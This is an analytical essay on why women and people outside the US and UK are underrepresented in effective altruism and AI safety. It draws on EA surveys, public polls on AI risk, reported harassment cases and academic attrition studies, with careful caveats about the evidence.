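In the comments on a post by Bakker and Bos, one reader argued that EA's gender ratio could hardly change while the movement recruited from a few male-dominated fields. Another replied that recruitment was not the problem in London, where the newcomers included as many women as men.

That reply is right about first visits, but a third commenter pointed out that disciplines could still affect who returns. Suppose 40% of people with technical degrees come back and only 15% of others, whatever their gender. If 60% of the men and 20% of the women have technical degrees, then

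men: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%

women: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%

These are almost exactly the observed rates, even though men and women with the same background behave identically in this example. The example's numbers are invented, and EA London's published figures do not include degrees. Comparing women and men from the same discipline would show whether discipline explains the gap. If it did, it would still be unclear why people without technical training found the events less worth returning to.

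### A focus group and a consultation

The London post describes two discussions held in summer 2018 to find out why women were not returning, one with four men and the other with three women, including the post's author. Both groups said they came for the ideas, the learning, the company and help with their careers. Both complained about the time it took and about feeling ill-informed or not clever enough, though the women put more emphasis on time. The women also mentioned hostility to feminism and occasional sexual harassment, but said neither had much effect on whether they came.

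These seven people cannot explain why women leave, because they all stayed. The author picked them for having the highest attendance of their gender, so a woman put off by her first event could not have been included. Seven people would also be too few to establish a difference between men and women. The author acknowledges both problems and recommends interviewing women who came three or more times and then stopped.

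Bakker and Bos gathered more opinions in November 2022 at an EA conference in Rotterdam. About 60 people, some 40 of them women, discussed in groups of five for 15 minutes why EA has relatively few women. They suggested that men recruit other men through their own networks, that outreach concentrates on science and engineering students, that few women give keynote talks, and that men dominate discussions. Some thought that EA's style of ethics appeals less to women, or that talk of high stakes makes women doubt themselves more.

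The session produced hypotheses, as Bakker and Bos acknowledge. They gave prompts to the participants, some of whom had known about EA for only a few weeks, and the written notes do not record how many people held each view. Several of the ideas can still be tested. For instance, if male networks were the main obstacle, one would expect fewer women at first events, but this did not happen in London.

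### Are women less interested in EA's ideas?

In London, at least, the even split between men and women at first events, talks and reading groups is evidence against a simpler explanation, that more men than women are interested in EA. One reader of the focus-group post suggested this explanation, and the author replied that the focus groups had found no difference in interest. That is weaker evidence because, as another reader pointed out, the participants were chosen for their high attendance and so were all interested already.

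Interest in EA can mean having heard of it or liking its ideas, and polls of the general public measure the two separately. Rethink Priorities polled about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 and found men two to three times as likely as women to know what EA was. At that ratio, women would be 25% to 33% of the people who know of EA, close to their share of its members. But only 1% to 2% of adults knew of it, or roughly 50 to 110 people in a poll of this size, so the ratio is uncertain. An earlier American poll, described in *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, used a looser standard and found a much smaller difference, with 7.6% of men and 5.8% of women aware of EA. On those figures, women would be 43% of the people who know of EA, and awareness would explain little of the gender gap in membership.

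Women liked the ideas at least as much as men did. When Rethink Priorities gave people who hadn't heard of EA a short description, women responded more favourably than the public as a whole. The *Kagan and Fitz survey* also found women more supportive after reading a description. But these descriptions present EA largely as a way of giving effectively to charity. Someone can approve of that without wanting to spend a career on engineered pandemics or AI, so the polls are better evidence of the movement's general appeal than of support for work on existential risk.

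### How members rate the risks

The EA Survey asks members how much priority each cause deserves. In 2020 Rethink Priorities averaged the ratings within groups of causes, including long-term causes, such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear security, and near-term ones, such as global poverty and mental health. Women and non-binary members rated near-term causes higher than men did, among both more and less engaged members. Ratings of long-term causes did not differ by gender among the more engaged members.

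Results from 2024 are similar. Women and non-binary respondents gave higher priority to climate change and mental health than men did. Men wanted to put only slightly more of EA's resources into long-term causes. The difference by engagement was much larger, with highly engaged respondents wanting to give long-term causes 39% of resources and less engaged respondents 30%.

Women who are deeply involved in EA care about existential risk about as much as the men do, so a lack of concern among committed members does not easily explain the low share of women in research. Women may still have been less interested on average when they joined, with those who cared less about these risks leaving later. This is plausible because disagreement over causes was the second most common reason members gave in 2019 for losing interest in EA over the previous year, and members who favour long-term causes tend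 to be more satisfied with the community. Recording how people rate these risks when they join, and checking who is still involved some years later, would help to show whether this happened.

### Concern about AI among the public and experts

Surveys outside EA confirm the Shorenstein Center's finding that women are more worried about AI than men. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 43% of American women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Only 11% of women expected a positive effect, half the share of men who did. An earlier study, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that men saw less risk than women in driverless cars, AI medical diagnosis and AI in general.

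Male AI experts were also more optimistic about AI than female experts in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, and the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that gender gaps were wider among the experts than in the public. AI safety recruits people much more like these experts than like the general public, so the expert results are stronger evidence than public polling against the idea that women in AI are too unconcerned to join the field.

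Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians to investigate why women see AI as riskier than men do (Hedrih 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). Asked to rate from 0 to 10 whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38 (ScienceBlog, *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*). The researchers also offered a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The gender gap appeared only among people who preferred the guaranteed money (The Brighter Side, *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*).

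An experiment in the same study tested the role of uncertainty. Participants read about a company adopting AI, and the researchers varied the stated probability that this would create more jobs than it destroyed. When a net gain in jobs was certain, women supported the company almost as much as men did, but when the probability was 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's 2.98. Because the researchers set the odds themselves, the experiment shows that the odds affected support. But it measured support for a company's use of AI when jobs were at stake, which is different from concern about human extinction.

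Men and women give almost the same answers about AI when asked about extinction itself. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults picked up to three causes they thought most likely to wipe out humanity.

| Possible cause of extinction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 57% | 52% |
| Climate change | 33% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 24% | 27% |
| An asteroid or meteor | 27% | 17% |
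| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% | 17% |

Only the difference on asteroids is clearly larger than chance would produce. In the same poll, 43% of women and 35% of men felt negative about AI in general, so women's additional concern seems to be about effects other than extinction. Rethink Priorities got a similar result in Britain in 2024 when it asked 1,452 adults to name three likely causes of extinction without giving them a list. About 9% named AI, with no reliable difference between men and women. Men were more likely to mention nuclear weapons, and women climate change.

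*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found women more afraid of a machine uprising than men, with scores of 3.10 and 2.95 on "fear of cybernetic revolt". The difference is small, and it was one of nine comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Men scored slightly higher on fear of losing jobs to AI.

### Why concern may not lead to a career

Worry about AI could keep some women away from the subject instead of drawing them into safety work. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found a 5.3-percentage-point gap between men and women in frequent personal use of generative AI, and a 9.3-point gap among people concerned about its effect on the environment. If people who avoid AI tools are also less likely to study how they work, the women most worried about AI may be among the least likely to do technical research on it. The study did not track careers, so this is a guess.

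Confidence may also matter. In the YouGov poll, 68% of men and 44% of women said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least fairly well. These self-ratings may reflect men's overconfidence as much as any difference in knowledge. Either way, people who feel ill-informed are probably less likely to apply for a research programme.

People who dislike gambles might also worry more about AI but be reluctant to stake a career on preventing a catastrophe that may never come. EA encourages its members to consider projects that will probably fail but would do enormous good if they succeeded, and members who are comfortable with such long shots tend to give AI risk a higher priority. If women are more averse to risk on average, as Borwein and colleagues found, this could help explain why their concern does not translate into equal numbers in the field. The EA Survey already asks about gender,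 career plans and willingness to back long shots, so Rethink Priorities could check whether the gap in research careers is smaller between men and women with the same attitude to risk.

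## Harassment complaints and the evidence on why women leave

The London attendance records show that women were less likely than men to return to effective altruism (EA) events, but they do not show why. One suggested reason is sexual harassment and how organisations deal with it. Since 2023 women in EA and AI safety have described such incidents publicly, and outside investigators have upheld at least one complaint. There is no reliable estimate of how common harassment is in these communities or how many women have left because of it. Among American university staff, women leave at higher rates than men, and the reason they give most often is a hostile or unpleasant workplace. But the difference in leaving rates is too small to produce a gender ratio like AI safety's.

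### The press reports of 2023

In February 2023 seven women connected to EA told TIME that they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault, much of it in the San Francisco Bay Area. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with people they had confided in and against documents from the time. The women partly blamed EA itself, citing its large male majority and how members' work, housing and romantic relationships overlapped. Many asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations control the movement's best jobs.

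Several said the community's reaction had upset them as much as the misconduct. One had posted on EA's online forum in November 2022 that the movement's culture was hostile to women, then removed the post after critical replies. Two others said a community mediator had put too much weight on the accused man's career. The mediator told TIME that this misrepresented her words, and the man denied the allegations.

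Julia Wise replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Oxford-based charity that supports the EA community. Wise acknowledged cases of sexual harassment but questioned whether the movement was responsible for them, since some of the accused were only loosely connected to it. In handling complaints, Wise tried to weigh the harm to an accused person if a complaint was wrong against the harm to others if it was right.

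A month later Bloomberg reported on the Bay Area circles where EA members, rationalists and AI safety researchers mix. It interviewed eight women, five of whom alleged sexual assault or misconduct. One said that after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, she lost job offers and invitations to speak. If so, a woman who is harassed can lose her place in the field without choosing to leave. At least two women appear in both reports, so the seven women in the earlier report and the eight in this one are at most 13 people.

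Bloomberg also described an earlier case at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. In 2018 a committee there largely cleared a volunteer of earlier allegations. After an outcry, the organisation called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned the man from its events. Some EA members objected that several of Bloomberg's cases were years old, that the article left out how organisations had dealt with them, and that it was mostly about rationalists.

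### A complaint at the Centre for Effective Altruism

In February 2026 Frances Lorenz, who had worked on CEA's conferences, published an account of how the charity handled her harassment complaint. The complaint was about a document that a colleague had written about her and sent to managers in November 2024. Lorenz says that several senior leaders, including the chief executive, received the document and took no action to protect her for about nine months. She learned of the document only because one recipient told her privately.

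Lorenz complained formally in August 2025, and outside lawyers concluded that the colleague's conduct was harassment. CEA told the two to avoid contact and promised new policies and training for managers. But it let the colleague keep working in the same office and attending the events Lorenz organised. She resigned and appealed to the board.

A second outside investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Lorenz, CEA's lawyers said the first review had not assessed whether the conduct was *sexual* harassment because she had not asked for that. After the appeal, the colleague left, CEA hired an experienced human resources manager, and Lorenz accepted a settlement without a confidentiality clause.

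The chief executive apologised publicly and said CEA had made substantial mistakes. He said the colleague had submitted the document as a complaint about someone else's behaviour, and that staff had focused on that complaint and overlooked the harm in the rest of the document. Lorenz rejected this explanation, pointing out that at least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 had seen the document. She also asked whether CEA had changed course because she planned to publish her account. The chief executive said the law limited what he could disclose.

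The case is unusually well documented, because two outside reviews upheld the complaint and the employer admitted its failings. Most of the 2023 allegations have no such public findings, although TIME corroborated the accounts it printed. The case involves only one charity, so it cannot show how other organisations behave.

### The proposal for minimum standards

In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (October 2026) called for reports of sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination, mainly from AI safety but also from EA more widely. Her co-organisers are Sarah Gokhale, who works on events at Coefficient Giving, and Geetha, a doctoral student in biosecurity. The organisers record each incident in a confidential call and accept second-hand accounts only from witnesses or people with evidence. Contributors must identify themselves to one organiser, but they decide what the group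 may share and how widely.

The organisers want to use the reports to persuade funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, to require minimum standards from the organisations they support. They plan to recommend policies, rules for conflicts of interest in complaints, support for victims, and codes of conduct for events and shared offices, and to publish an open letter for people in the field to sign. They have no funding for the project and are working independently of their employers, though one employer is a funder they hope to influence. They acknowledge that they do not know all the details of the funders' existing standards.

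Funders have leverage over small non-profits that depend on a few grants, but much less over AI companies, which employ many safety researchers and do not need the money. A funder that asked only for a written policy would have found nothing wrong at CEA, whose policy already required managers to act on suspected harassment. Lorenz has argued that the lack of a policy was not the problem. Requiring an outside investigator whenever a complaint involves senior staff, or a deadline for acting on complaints, would have addressed more of what went wrong in her case.

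Neither kind of rule has strong evidence behind it. *How harassment is depriving universities of talent* (Litzellachner, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review that found little rigorous evidence that most conventional measures, including policies, training and support for victims, work in the long term. If funders adopted standards at different times, researchers could compare complaints and departures before and after adoption. Complaints would probably rise at first if the standards made reporting easier.

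### Why there is no reliable rate

Collecting incidents can show that the same failures recur in different organisations, but not how common they are, because people choose whether to come forward and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences. Complaints to CEA have the same limitation. Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She said it was hard to compare EA with the rest of society because the movement has no list of members.

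One EA member later tried to estimate the rate of sexual misconduct in EA from the 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA had listed for 2021. The member judged that three to six of these clearly involved sexual misconduct, which gives a rate of 0.03% to 0.13% a year if EA has between 4,700 and 10,000 people. The member estimated the rate of sexual misconduct disclosures at Harvard, Stanford and MIT to be roughly 0.6% to 2% a year, and doubted that EA was unusually bad.

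These figures compare reports, though, and the share of incidents that people report can differ greatly between communities. Suppose two communities each have 1,000 members. The first has 20 incidents a year and members report one in 20, while the second has 10 and members report half. The first would have one report and the second five, so the first would look five times safer despite having twice as many incidents. Another EA member's account gives a reason to suspect under-reporting in EA. This person described unwanted flirtation at more than half of about ten EA conferences and at none of about 20 other conferences, but had reported none of it, partly because EA is both a social and a professional community and it was unclear what its rules allowed.

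Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying people directly. In a survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, 18% of women who identified with EA said they had been sexually harassed at work, compared with 20% of other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. Women in EA did not report more harassment than other women, but the figures cover their whole lives, including jobs and relationships unrelated to EA. The blogger who ran the survey doubted that any conclusion could be drawn from it.

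CEA has tried to collect better data. Catherine's *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* describes a project that CEA began in December 2022, after women had posted about their experiences on EA's forum. A year later, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) invited members to take a survey that CEA had requested, mainly about sexual harassment and gender-related experiences. CEA also carried out about 40 interviews, but the member who made the comparison with universities could find no published results from the project.

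### How often women leave academic jobs

*Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty* (Spoon, LaBerge and colleagues, 2023) examines how often academics leave and why. It uses employment records from 2011 to 2020 for 245,270 tenured and tenure-track academics at 391 American universities. According to CU Boulder's *Harsh workplace climate is pushing women out of academia* (2023), women were 6% more likely than men to leave in a given year as assistant professors, the most junior rank, and 19% more likely as full professors. These differences are relative, so if 5% of male full professors left in a year, just under 6% of female full professors would.

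The gap was larger outside science and engineering. In a presentation of the results, Spoon and colleagues report that female assistant professors were no more likely to leave than male ones in any area of science or engineering. Assistant professors in these fields are the closest match for AI safety researchers, most of whom are young and have technical training, so this finding is a reason to expect a small gap in AI safety too.

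Women can leave a field at a higher rate than men even where they are the majority, as in academic psychology. *Mapping the Gender Attrition Gap in Academic Psychology* follows 78,216 researchers who began publishing between 2000 and 2014, 62% of them women. After five years, 70% of the women and 76% of the men were still publishing. Among those who started between 2010 and 2014, women's yearly risk of stopping was about three percentage points higher than men's, even after adjusting for publications, collaborators and institutions. The study had no data on workplace climate or parenthood, so it could not test either explanation.

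The gender gap in attrition appears to be shrinking in science as a whole. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, compared 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 with 232,843 who first published in 2010, in 38 mostly rich countries. They concluded that "attrition is becoming ever less gendered", with large differences between disciplines. In American academic medicine, however, the gap widens over a career. *Race, Gender, and Faculty Retention in Academic Medicine* reports that women's retention was 1.5 percentage points below men's after three years and 4.7 points below after 25. Both findings can be true, because the gap can be smaller in newer generations and still grow as each generation ages.

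In the studies of psychology and of scientists in 38 countries, people count as having left when they stop publishing. This definition suits universities but works badly for AI safety, where much of the work is never published in a journal. If men and women moved to company jobs or to writing on forums at different rates, the data would show a gender gap in attrition even if nobody had left the field.

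### Why academics say they leave

Spoon and colleagues also surveyed more than 10,000 current and former academics for the 2023 study. Women most often cited workplace climate as their reason for leaving, including poor leadership, harassment, discrimination and a feeling of not belonging. Men were about as likely as women to leave for better work-life balance. Women were more likely than men to feel pushed out of their jobs and less likely to feel drawn to better ones.

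These reasons differed even in groups where men and women left at the same rate. Suppose, for example, that out of 100 men, 10 leave for better jobs and 2 leave because colleagues treat them badly, while out of 100 women, 6 leave for each reason. The leaving rate is 12% for both, but three times as many women as men leave because of bad treatment. Well-paid company jobs could hide such a problem in AI safety, so equal leaving rates would not show that women were treated as well as men.

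In *Devaluation underlies gendered US faculty departures across disciplines and institutions*, Spoon, Mendy and colleagues (2026) later sorted 6,615 written answers from the same survey about what needed to change. Among current academics, 38% of women and 16% of men described "devaluation", meaning they felt excluded, disrespected, mistreated or held to different standards. The gap was 18 percentage points in computer science, one of the smallest of any field, and 39 in engineering. The gap had no clear relation to the share of women in a field, which is some evidence that being in a small minority is not enough to cause the problem.

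Devaluation was also the topic most strongly associated with the gender gap in leaving. The 2026 paper warns against reading this as cause and effect, and only 14.1% of the people contacted answered the survey. Its check against later employment records gives only weak support for the link. Of the women who left within two years of the survey, 45% had mentioned devaluation, compared with 14% of the men who left. But 38% of all women and 16% of all men had mentioned it, so most of that contrast reflects a general difference between men and women. Only 42 women left, so the difference between 45% and 38% could easily be chance.

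None of these figures isolates harassment, because "climate" and "devaluation" also cover everyday slights and bad management. Litzellachner and colleagues measured harassment separately in a survey of 732 academics in science and engineering at 40 British universities. Women reported more harassment than men. People who reported more harassment tended to rate their workplace climate lower and have less confidence in their careers. Those with less confidence more often planned to leave.

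But this indirect link was small, and the simple correlation between harassment and planning to stay was close to zero (0.05). Among people with similar views of their workplace and their own prospects, those who reported more harassment were slightly *more* likely to plan to stay. Litzellachner and colleagues suggest that an employer who handles an incident well may gain the victim's trust, but they did not measure how employers had responded. Alternatively, many of the people whom harassment drives out may already have left. The team also excluded 74 people who expected to stop doing research altogether within five years, some of whom may have had the worst experiences. Its measure combined harassment people had suffered with harassment they had witnessed, and covered religion, class, disability and ethnicity as well as gender and sexuality.

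### Could attrition account for the gap in AI safety?

If women left AI safety at a rate 19% higher than men, the same gap as among full professors, the field's gender balance would change only slowly. For example, if a group of newcomers were 30% women, and 10% of the men and 11.9% of the women left each year, women would be about 28% of those remaining after five years.

Women would have to leave at a much higher rate than men for departures alone to explain the difference between the 28% of women among people who passed the MATS selection bar and the roughly 10% in AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers. If 10% of men left each year, 30% of women would have to leave each year to produce that difference in five years. No academic study described here found close to a threefold gap. Most of the difference more likely comes from earlier intakes with fewer women and from women the survey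 missed.

Universities may be a poor guide to AI safety, though. The field is small, a few funders and employers decide many careers, and colleagues often share houses and friends. Someone who complains about a colleague may therefore risk more than a professor would. Many organisations are also too small to have experienced human resources staff. But a researcher with technical skills can often find another job without leaving the field.

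Lorenz resigned from CEA over the handling of her complaint, and Gokhale says she left for the same reason. Both still work in the field, Lorenz at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and Gokhale at Coefficient Giving. They work on events, so a count of authors would not have recorded their departures even if they had left the field.

Existing records could help measure how many people leave. MATS already tracks what its former participants do, and could publish the share of men and of women still in the field after one, three and five years. Employers could ask departing staff why they are leaving, preferably through an outside interviewer. Gokhale says that in an exit interview she criticised CEA's handling of the case, and that nobody passed the criticism on to its leaders.

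## Why existential-risk institutions gathered in the United States and United Kingdom

Most organisations that study existential risk are in the United States or Britain, so people elsewhere usually have to move, work remotely or start their own organisation to join the field. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) lists 18 university institutes that specialise in existential risk or include it as one focus. Eleven are American, two British, three in continental Europe and two in Asia. The first British centres were founded at Oxford and Cambridge largely because a few donors had contacts there, but this does not explain why the two countries still dominate. Other suggested causes are funding, jobs, conferences, the English language, visas and personal networks, though the evidence for most of them is thin.

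The list is only a rough guide. Sundaram and Mani work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and may know British and American institutes best. They also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on existential risks, yet they list institutes at Kyoto University and Peking University among those mainly devoted to these risks.

### How the main centres began

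| Founded | Organisation | Current or last base | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally the Singularity Institute | Berkeley, California | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), closed in 2024 | Oxford | Nick Bostrom |
| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | United States | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett |
| 2012 | CSER | Cambridge, England | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn |
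| 2014 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Campbell, California | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and three others |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley, California | Stuart Russell |
| 2017 | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Lafayette, Colorado | David Denkenberger |

FHI owed its start to a rich Oxford graduate, the technology writer James Martin. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard from his fellow philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom then sat next to Martin at a donor dinner. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history.

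According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, FHI's first grants from Martin's new Oxford school totalled £1.3 million up to 2012, less than 2% of the gift. The university set FHI up for only three years. Sandberg finds it surprising that FHI started at all, because academic funders prefer subjects with a track record and a clear home discipline, and FHI had neither. It did have a sympathetic host in Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened two years earlier and shared its offices with FHI.

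CSER also began with a donor and a chance meeting. Price, a philosopher, has described sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who helped create Skype. They founded the centre with Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, at Cambridge, where Price and Rees were professors. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Tallinn was Estonian and the meeting took place in Denmark, so the choice of Cambridge depended on where Price and Rees worked.

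The Berkeley groups have a history partly separate from Oxford's. MIRI is five years older than FHI, but Berkeley and Oxford soon had close links. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI started in 2006, led to LessWrong, where much alignment research later appeared.

AI companies then created many more safety jobs in the same two countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The companies are probably in these cities more because of the software engineers and investors there than because of existential-risk research, although DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis presented at an FHI conference in 2011, soon after starting the company. In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute to test advanced AI. FHI's researchers had given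 evidence to the British parliament and some had worked in government on secondment, which may have made British ministers more receptive to the idea, but this is a guess. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others have since set up similar institutes.

### Funders and where their money went

Complaints about funding often focus on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Sandberg's description of FHI's accounts, Coefficient Giving became the institute's main funder only late in FHI's history.

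| Source of FHI's money | Where the funder is based | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford | Britain | £2.5 million | 2006–2014 |
| Amlin, an insurance company | Britain | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | Various or unstated | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
| FLI | United States | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| European Research Council | European Union | €2 million | After 2014 |
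| Open Philanthropy | United States | £14.9 million | 2017–2018 |

Open Philanthropy's two grants came to more than three times what the first three sources had given in FHI's first 11 years. The larger grant, £13.3 million, was then the biggest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. American money helped FHI grow, but it doesn't explain why the institute was in Oxford, because the first American grant in the table came in 2015, ten years after the institute was set up there. The grants also show that funders can support institutions outside their own country.

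A funder can favour places it knows. An American grant-maker whose staff have colleagues in Oxford might fund a project there over an equally good one in Jakarta. Testing this would require data on where both applicants and recipients are based.

Even a simple total of grants by country could mislead. Much of the £13.3 million went unspent because the philosophy faculty restricted hiring, so a total based on awards would overstate how much was spent on research in Britain. A grant to a Californian organisation might also pay someone working in Brazil. It would be better to record where the people paid from each grant live.

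In *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, Beard and Levy provide some evidence that access to funders is a problem. They surveyed people in the field and, according to CSER, carried out a dozen interviews. Some interviewees struggled to get funding or had become unwilling to ask certain bodies for support. But everyone in the study already identified with the field, and they were studying exclusion in general, so the findings do not show whether a researcher's country makes funding harder to get.

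### Where effective altruists live

The EA Survey gives a better idea of where potential recruits are. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. The survey team added in a comment that about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, about half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

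Dividing these shares by population gives a different ranking. The last column below uses approximate populations and sets the American rate at 1.

| Place | Share of respondents | Population | Respondents per person, compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 340 million | 1 |
| Britain | 13.5% | 69 million | 1.9 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 84 million | 0.8 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 18 million | 3.2 |
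| Canada | 4.8% | 41 million | 1.2 |
| Australia | 3.9% | 27 million | 1.4 |
| Low- and middle-income countries | 7% | 6.7 billion | 0.01 |

Americans are not unusually likely to be in the movement by the standards of rich countries. The Dutch rate is about three times as high, and the German rate is not far below the American one. The survey team warns that rates per person are unreliable for small countries, where one or two extra responses can change the ranking and a keen local organiser can get nearly every member to answer. These effects could explain why Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, supplied 1.9% of respondents, but they are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference between the United States and poorer countries.

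Highly engaged members, the most likely recruits, made up 41% of respondents in Britain, 28% in the rest of Europe, 24% in the United States and 25% elsewhere. Weighting these percentages by each region's share of respondents gives an estimate that 20% of highly engaged members live in Britain and 30% in the United States, so roughly half live outside the two countries. Yet 13 of the 18 university institutes on Sundaram and Mani's list are in those countries, and researchers there wrote about 60% of publications on global catastrophic risk.

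The institutions therefore seem more concentrated than the people who might staff them. A shortage of interested people does not look like the main obstacle in continental Europe, but it might be in poorer countries, because so few people there belong to the movement. However, the survey would not include someone in Nairobi who works on pandemics or AI without any tie to the movement.

### Jobs in a few cities

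London had the largest share of respondents (6.7%), followed by the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%), Washington (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Together these four have fewer than a fifth of respondents, and most members live outside the movement's major hubs.

Committed people may have moved to certain cities for jobs, or living near the organisations may have made them more committed. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement, compared with 51% in Washington and 49% in London. Asking people why they moved and how engaged they were beforehand could distinguish the two explanations. Washington's share of respondents has also risen since the early surveys, which Elsey and Moss think may reflect more policy work. That would fit the idea that people follow jobs, though a city's share also depends on how hard local groups promote the survey.

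University hiring rules can narrow the pool of candidates further. Sandberg writes that Oxford's requirements made it nearly impossible for FHI to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant being a postdoctoral researcher from an elite university. Sandberg adds that in some cases this effectively blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups, but does not say how many cases there were or which groups were affected. This is an insider's account of one institute, but a rule like this would put applicants from less famous universities at a disadvantage even if the institute wanted to hire them.

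### How migration changes the count

Affiliation counts can make the field's origins look more concentrated than they are. Bostrom and Sandberg are both from Sweden, but their work at FHI counts as British. In 2024 the EA Survey reported country of origin for the first time, which makes it possible to estimate this effect among members.

| Country | Respondents living there | Residents who come from another country | Respondents who both live there and come from there |
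|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 12.4% | 30.1% |
| Britain | 13.5% | 34.1% | 8.9% |
| Both | 47.9% | 18.5% | 39.0% |

Almost half of respondents live in the United States or United Kingdom, but only 39% live in the one they come from. Counting by residence therefore overstates the share who come from these countries. The overstatement is less than nine percentage points, because a count by origin would also include Americans and Britons who live abroad, including in each other's countries.

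The same adjustment can be tried on the 60% of catastrophic-risk publications with American or British affiliations. If authors had migrated at the same rates as survey respondents, people working in their own country would account for between 40% and 53% of all publications, depending on how the 60% divides between the United States and Britain. Researchers may move more often than other members, which would lower the figure. Even 40% would be eight times the two countries' share of the world's population, so adjusting for migration only partly reduces the imbalance.

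Migration also doesn't necessarily bring in people from poorer countries. Switzerland has the highest proportion of incomers in the survey, at 62%, but most of them are from neighbouring Germany, followed by France. An institute in Zurich could have an international staff who all grew up within a few hundred kilometres of it. The 7% figure for low- and middle-income countries, meanwhile, excludes anyone who has left. To see who is missing from the field, researchers would need a table showing both country of origin and country of residence.

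### English as the working language

Most writing about effective altruism is in English, which could have given English-speaking countries a head start. Elsey and Moss found that four of the five countries with the oldest respondents were mostly English-speaking, and suggested that people there may have joined earlier and aged with the movement. The fifth was the Netherlands, where most people speak English well. But Dutch respondents are older than their time in the movement would predict, so an early start does not explain their age.

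Knowing English is clearly not enough. It is an official language in India and the Philippines, yet those two countries, together with Brazil and China, supply only about 3.5% of respondents. Living in an English-speaking country is not necessary either, as the Dutch and German figures show. Language might still matter more for research careers than for membership, since people can read a blog in a second language long before they can write a competitive grant application in it. Comparing success rates for applicants with similar research records but different first languages would help measure this.

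### Visas

Visa rules could explain why people elsewhere find it hard to join institutions in Oxford or Berkeley, though they cannot easily explain why founders chose those places. The United States caps most new visas for skilled workers but exempts universities, so a small non-profit may have more trouble than a university in hiring a foreigner.

Short contracts would make the problem worse. FHI usually hired researchers for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of them. A researcher whose right to stay in the country depends on the job may have to leave when the contract ends. People with families might decide not to apply because of that risk.

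The higher share of immigrants among EA Survey respondents in Britain (34.1%, against 12.4% in the United States) does not show that British visa rules are easier, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. The United States has five times as many people to recruit from at home, and until 2021 European Union citizens could take British jobs without a visa. The figures for both countries also exclude people who failed to get a visa.

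Britain's departure from the European Union offers a better test of whether visas affect recruitment. Since January 2021, new arrivals from France or Germany have generally needed a visa to work in Britain, while Americans needed one both before and after. If British institutes' recruitment of Europeans fell after 2020 and their recruitment of Americans did not, visas would be a likely reason. The pandemic also affected travel at that time, but it did so for Americans as well as Europeans.

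### Conferences and personal contacts

Conferences could make the field harder to enter for people who live far from them. Jehn and colleagues recommend creating new conferences and giving geographic diversity a higher priority. Sandberg's history of FHI mentions several important meetings in Britain and the United States. FHI held its 2008 catastrophic-risk conference in Oxford and hosted several meetings on AI there between 2011 and 2013. FLI organised influential AI conferences in Puerto Rico, a US territory, in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017. These meetings are not a fair sample of the field's events, since a history of an Oxford institute will naturally mention many held in Oxford.

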